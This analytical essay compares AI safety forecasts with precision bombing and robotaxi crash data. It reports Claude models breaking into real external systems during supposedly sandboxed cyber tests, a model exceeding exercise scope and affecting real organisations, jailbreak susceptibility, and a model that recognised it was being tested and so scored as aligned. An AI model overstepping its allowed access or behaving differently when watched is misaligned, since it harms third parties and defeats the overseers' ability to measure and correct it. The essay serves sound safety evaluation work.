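In 2026 Anthropic published a count of failures along with the number of cases it had searched, which armed forces have seldom done. In these failures, Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that public versions have.

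Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. That search missed some records, and a fourth case turned up in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

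The UK government's AI Security Institute separately tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

| What the investigators searched | Incidents | Rate |
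|---|---|---|
| Tests in which Anthropic believed a model could reach the internet (first search) | 3 in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Tests, training runs and other records of many kinds | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| UK institute's runs of one model, with internet access on | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |

All three rates can be correct. Most of the 481 million records probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the second rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it has one. The third rate comes from a different model, counts a wider range of misconduct, and is based on only 43 runs. A forecaster could quote one in 120 million to reassure people or one in five to alarm them.

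None of these figures covers ordinary use by customers, and there seems to be no published rate of serious harm per use for any general-purpose AI system. With air strikes, outsiders could sometimes find the dead but did not know how many strikes had harmed nobody. AI companies, by contrast, know how many conversations people have with their models, but most harm from a conversation would happen later, where the company can't see it.

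Without that rate, nobody can do the sum that matters most for the total. Suppose that one conversation in a million leads to serious harm and that people have a billion conversations a month, which makes 1,000 cases. If developers make the system ten times safer and its use grows twentyfold, there will be 2,000. (Some of those people would have come to harm without the AI too, perhaps after taking worse advice from someone else. The defenders of guided weapons make the same kind of argument, and it is equally hard to test.)

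There is better evidence that developers move AI into harder settings, much as air forces began bombing targets in towns once guided bombs made this seem acceptable. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues explain that this had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models were using software tools to act on their own.

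### A promise that has largely held

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has promised that its cars would crash less than human drivers, and so far they have. The company counts 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the reduction is 95 percent. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together, the 82 percent and 841 figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

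These are the company's own numbers, but outsiders have checked an earlier part of the record. Comparing the cars with human drivers is hard because, until 2025, federal rules required driverless car companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers in the United States fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, or all three discussed it. They kept about 22 percent of 736 incidents. They compared these with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same cities and years, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

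This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Chance could move a count of 64 by about 16 in either direction, so the reduction could be anywhere from 61 to 76 percent. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent, close to Waymo's own later figure. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, it was 4 percent higher.

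Waymo's promise of fewer crashes was easier to test than the promise of precise bombing. Investigators could count crashes, and the company published its mileage, so they could calculate crash rates. They could also compare those rates with those of the millions of people driving in the same cities in the same years. Air forces have never been able to compare a war with an identical one fought without their new weapon. Waymo's cars also operated only in particular cities and, for years, only on surface streets.

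Waymo has had more trouble outside those conditions. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. After its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, it paused freeway rides, made changes, and gradually brought them back from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California regulators barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to the motoring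 site Carscoops (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, and the incidents don't cancel its record on city streets. But that record could not have been used to predict them, because IIHS had compared Waymo's cars with human drivers only on other kinds of road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions of the car that may no longer exist.

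Waymo's record is also weaker evidence about the rarest harms. IIHS found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had a better than even chance of driving that far without a death.

### Objections to the comparison

Bombs are meant to kill people, unlike taxis and chatbots. Officers approve strikes that they expect to kill bystanders, and these decisions cause a large part of the civilian toll but have no close counterpart in most uses of AI. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, however, was unintended. It went ahead because several reviewers relied on the same wrong records, and software reviewers can make the same mistake.

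Enemies also adapt, as Islamic State fighters did when they tunnelled between buildings. Pedestrians don't look for ways to make robotaxis hit them, so adaptation is a fairly small threat to Waymo's figures. It is a much larger threat to chatbots, because some users work hard to talk models out of their safeguards, which researchers call jailbreaking. Kutasov and colleagues list greater susceptibility to jailbreaking among the faults that Anthropic found in Claude 4.

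The best argument for optimism is that developers can correct software quickly. An air force with 10,000 faulty bombs has to replace them, while a company can repair every copy of a program at once. A month after disclosing the first three break-ins, Anthropic published a list of changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But the company traced the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two alignment faults it had already described in documents published with earlier models. It had also missed a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Waymo's first freeway repair failed. A quick repair helps only after somebody has noticed the fault and understood its cause. Shared software also repeats one mistake in every copy,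 much as LeMay's formations all released their bombs on one man's judgement.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. A history of failed promises can't show how often promises of safety fail, because it would look the same whether 20 or 80 of every 100 had failed. Commercial flying became far safer over the same century, so it would be a mistake to give an AI forecast poor odds merely because airmen were wrong about bombing. People have also exaggerated danger. British officials prepared for casualties on a scale that never came, and this harmed policy well before the war. The history still provides a list of specific faults to look for in forecasts. The evidence that some AI forecasts share these faults comes from AI research and doesn't depend on the history of bombing.

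### Where AI is unlike a bomb

An AI model, unlike a bomb, may behave differently when it is being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent misaligned on Anthropic's tests, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

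A model that reacts to being tested poses a worse problem than the old gap between practice and combat. The planners of 1941 allowed for combat by multiplying the practice error, and they came close to the truth. No such multiplier works if the model reacts to the test itself. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and recognises 95 percent of tests. Its measured rate is 0.5 percent. If the next version recognises 99 percent of tests and is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate drops to 0.1 percent, and its developers will report a fivefold improvement even though it behaves just as badly in use.

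Greater capability also affects safety differently in AI than in weapons. A more accurate bomb is more capable and kills fewer people by missing. METR's reviewers, by contrast, rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on AI safety research, argues that methods for monitoring and controlling AI will probably stop working once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows where that point lies, and the methods may all fail at about the same time. This argument is about future systems, and nobody has tested it. The reviews before the Belgrade strike did fail together, but the CIA could work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

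Some forecasts also concern events so rare or so large that counting can't check them. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident only that its chance is below about 3/n per trial. A billion uses without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with about three catastrophes in the next billion. Dented cars soon become common enough to count, but a forecast about losing human control over AI has to rest on reasoning about the system. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring that risk.

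### Questions to put to a forecast

1. **What harm does it count, and who counts it?** The auditors of the 1991 Gulf War could class a strike as a success if it destroyed the wrong kind of building. Waymo counts injury crashes, and IIHS could check because the law requires companies to report them.

2. **What is the denominator?** IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police among the cars of Cruise, a former rival of Waymo. It could not say whether that was many or few, because Cruise did not publish its mileage. For an AI model, the denominator should contain only cases in which it had an opportunity to do the harm.

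3. **Safer than what?** Zenko and Wolf's finding that drones were thirty times as deadly as crewed aircraft compared different wars. Teoh and colleagues compared cars and people in the same cities, in the same years and on the same kinds of road.

4. **How much will people use it?** With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would raise the total number only if they drove more than five and a half times the miles they replaced. Nobody can work out the equivalent figure for chatbots until somebody measures the harm per use.

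5. **Did the developers test it on anything unlike its training, and could it recognise the test?** Kutasov and colleagues found that a good score on familiar cases did not carry over to their audit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score came from a model that knew it was being watched.

6. **What keeps the harm low, and how long will that last?** Limited capability is a reason with an expiry date, and so is a restricted setting, as Waymo found on the freeways. Cotra thinks it hard to put a confident limit on the risk from AI even a few months ahead.

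7. **Who would notice if it were wrong, and what could they do?** GAO's public audit of smart bombs came out five years after the Gulf War, when the government had already bought the weapons. California barred Waymo from its freeways six days after three of its cars drove into the closed road. Even so, David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that the present system for collecting crash data could not keep continuous watch over a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues add that researchers cannot go on reading incident reports by hand as the number of incidents grows.
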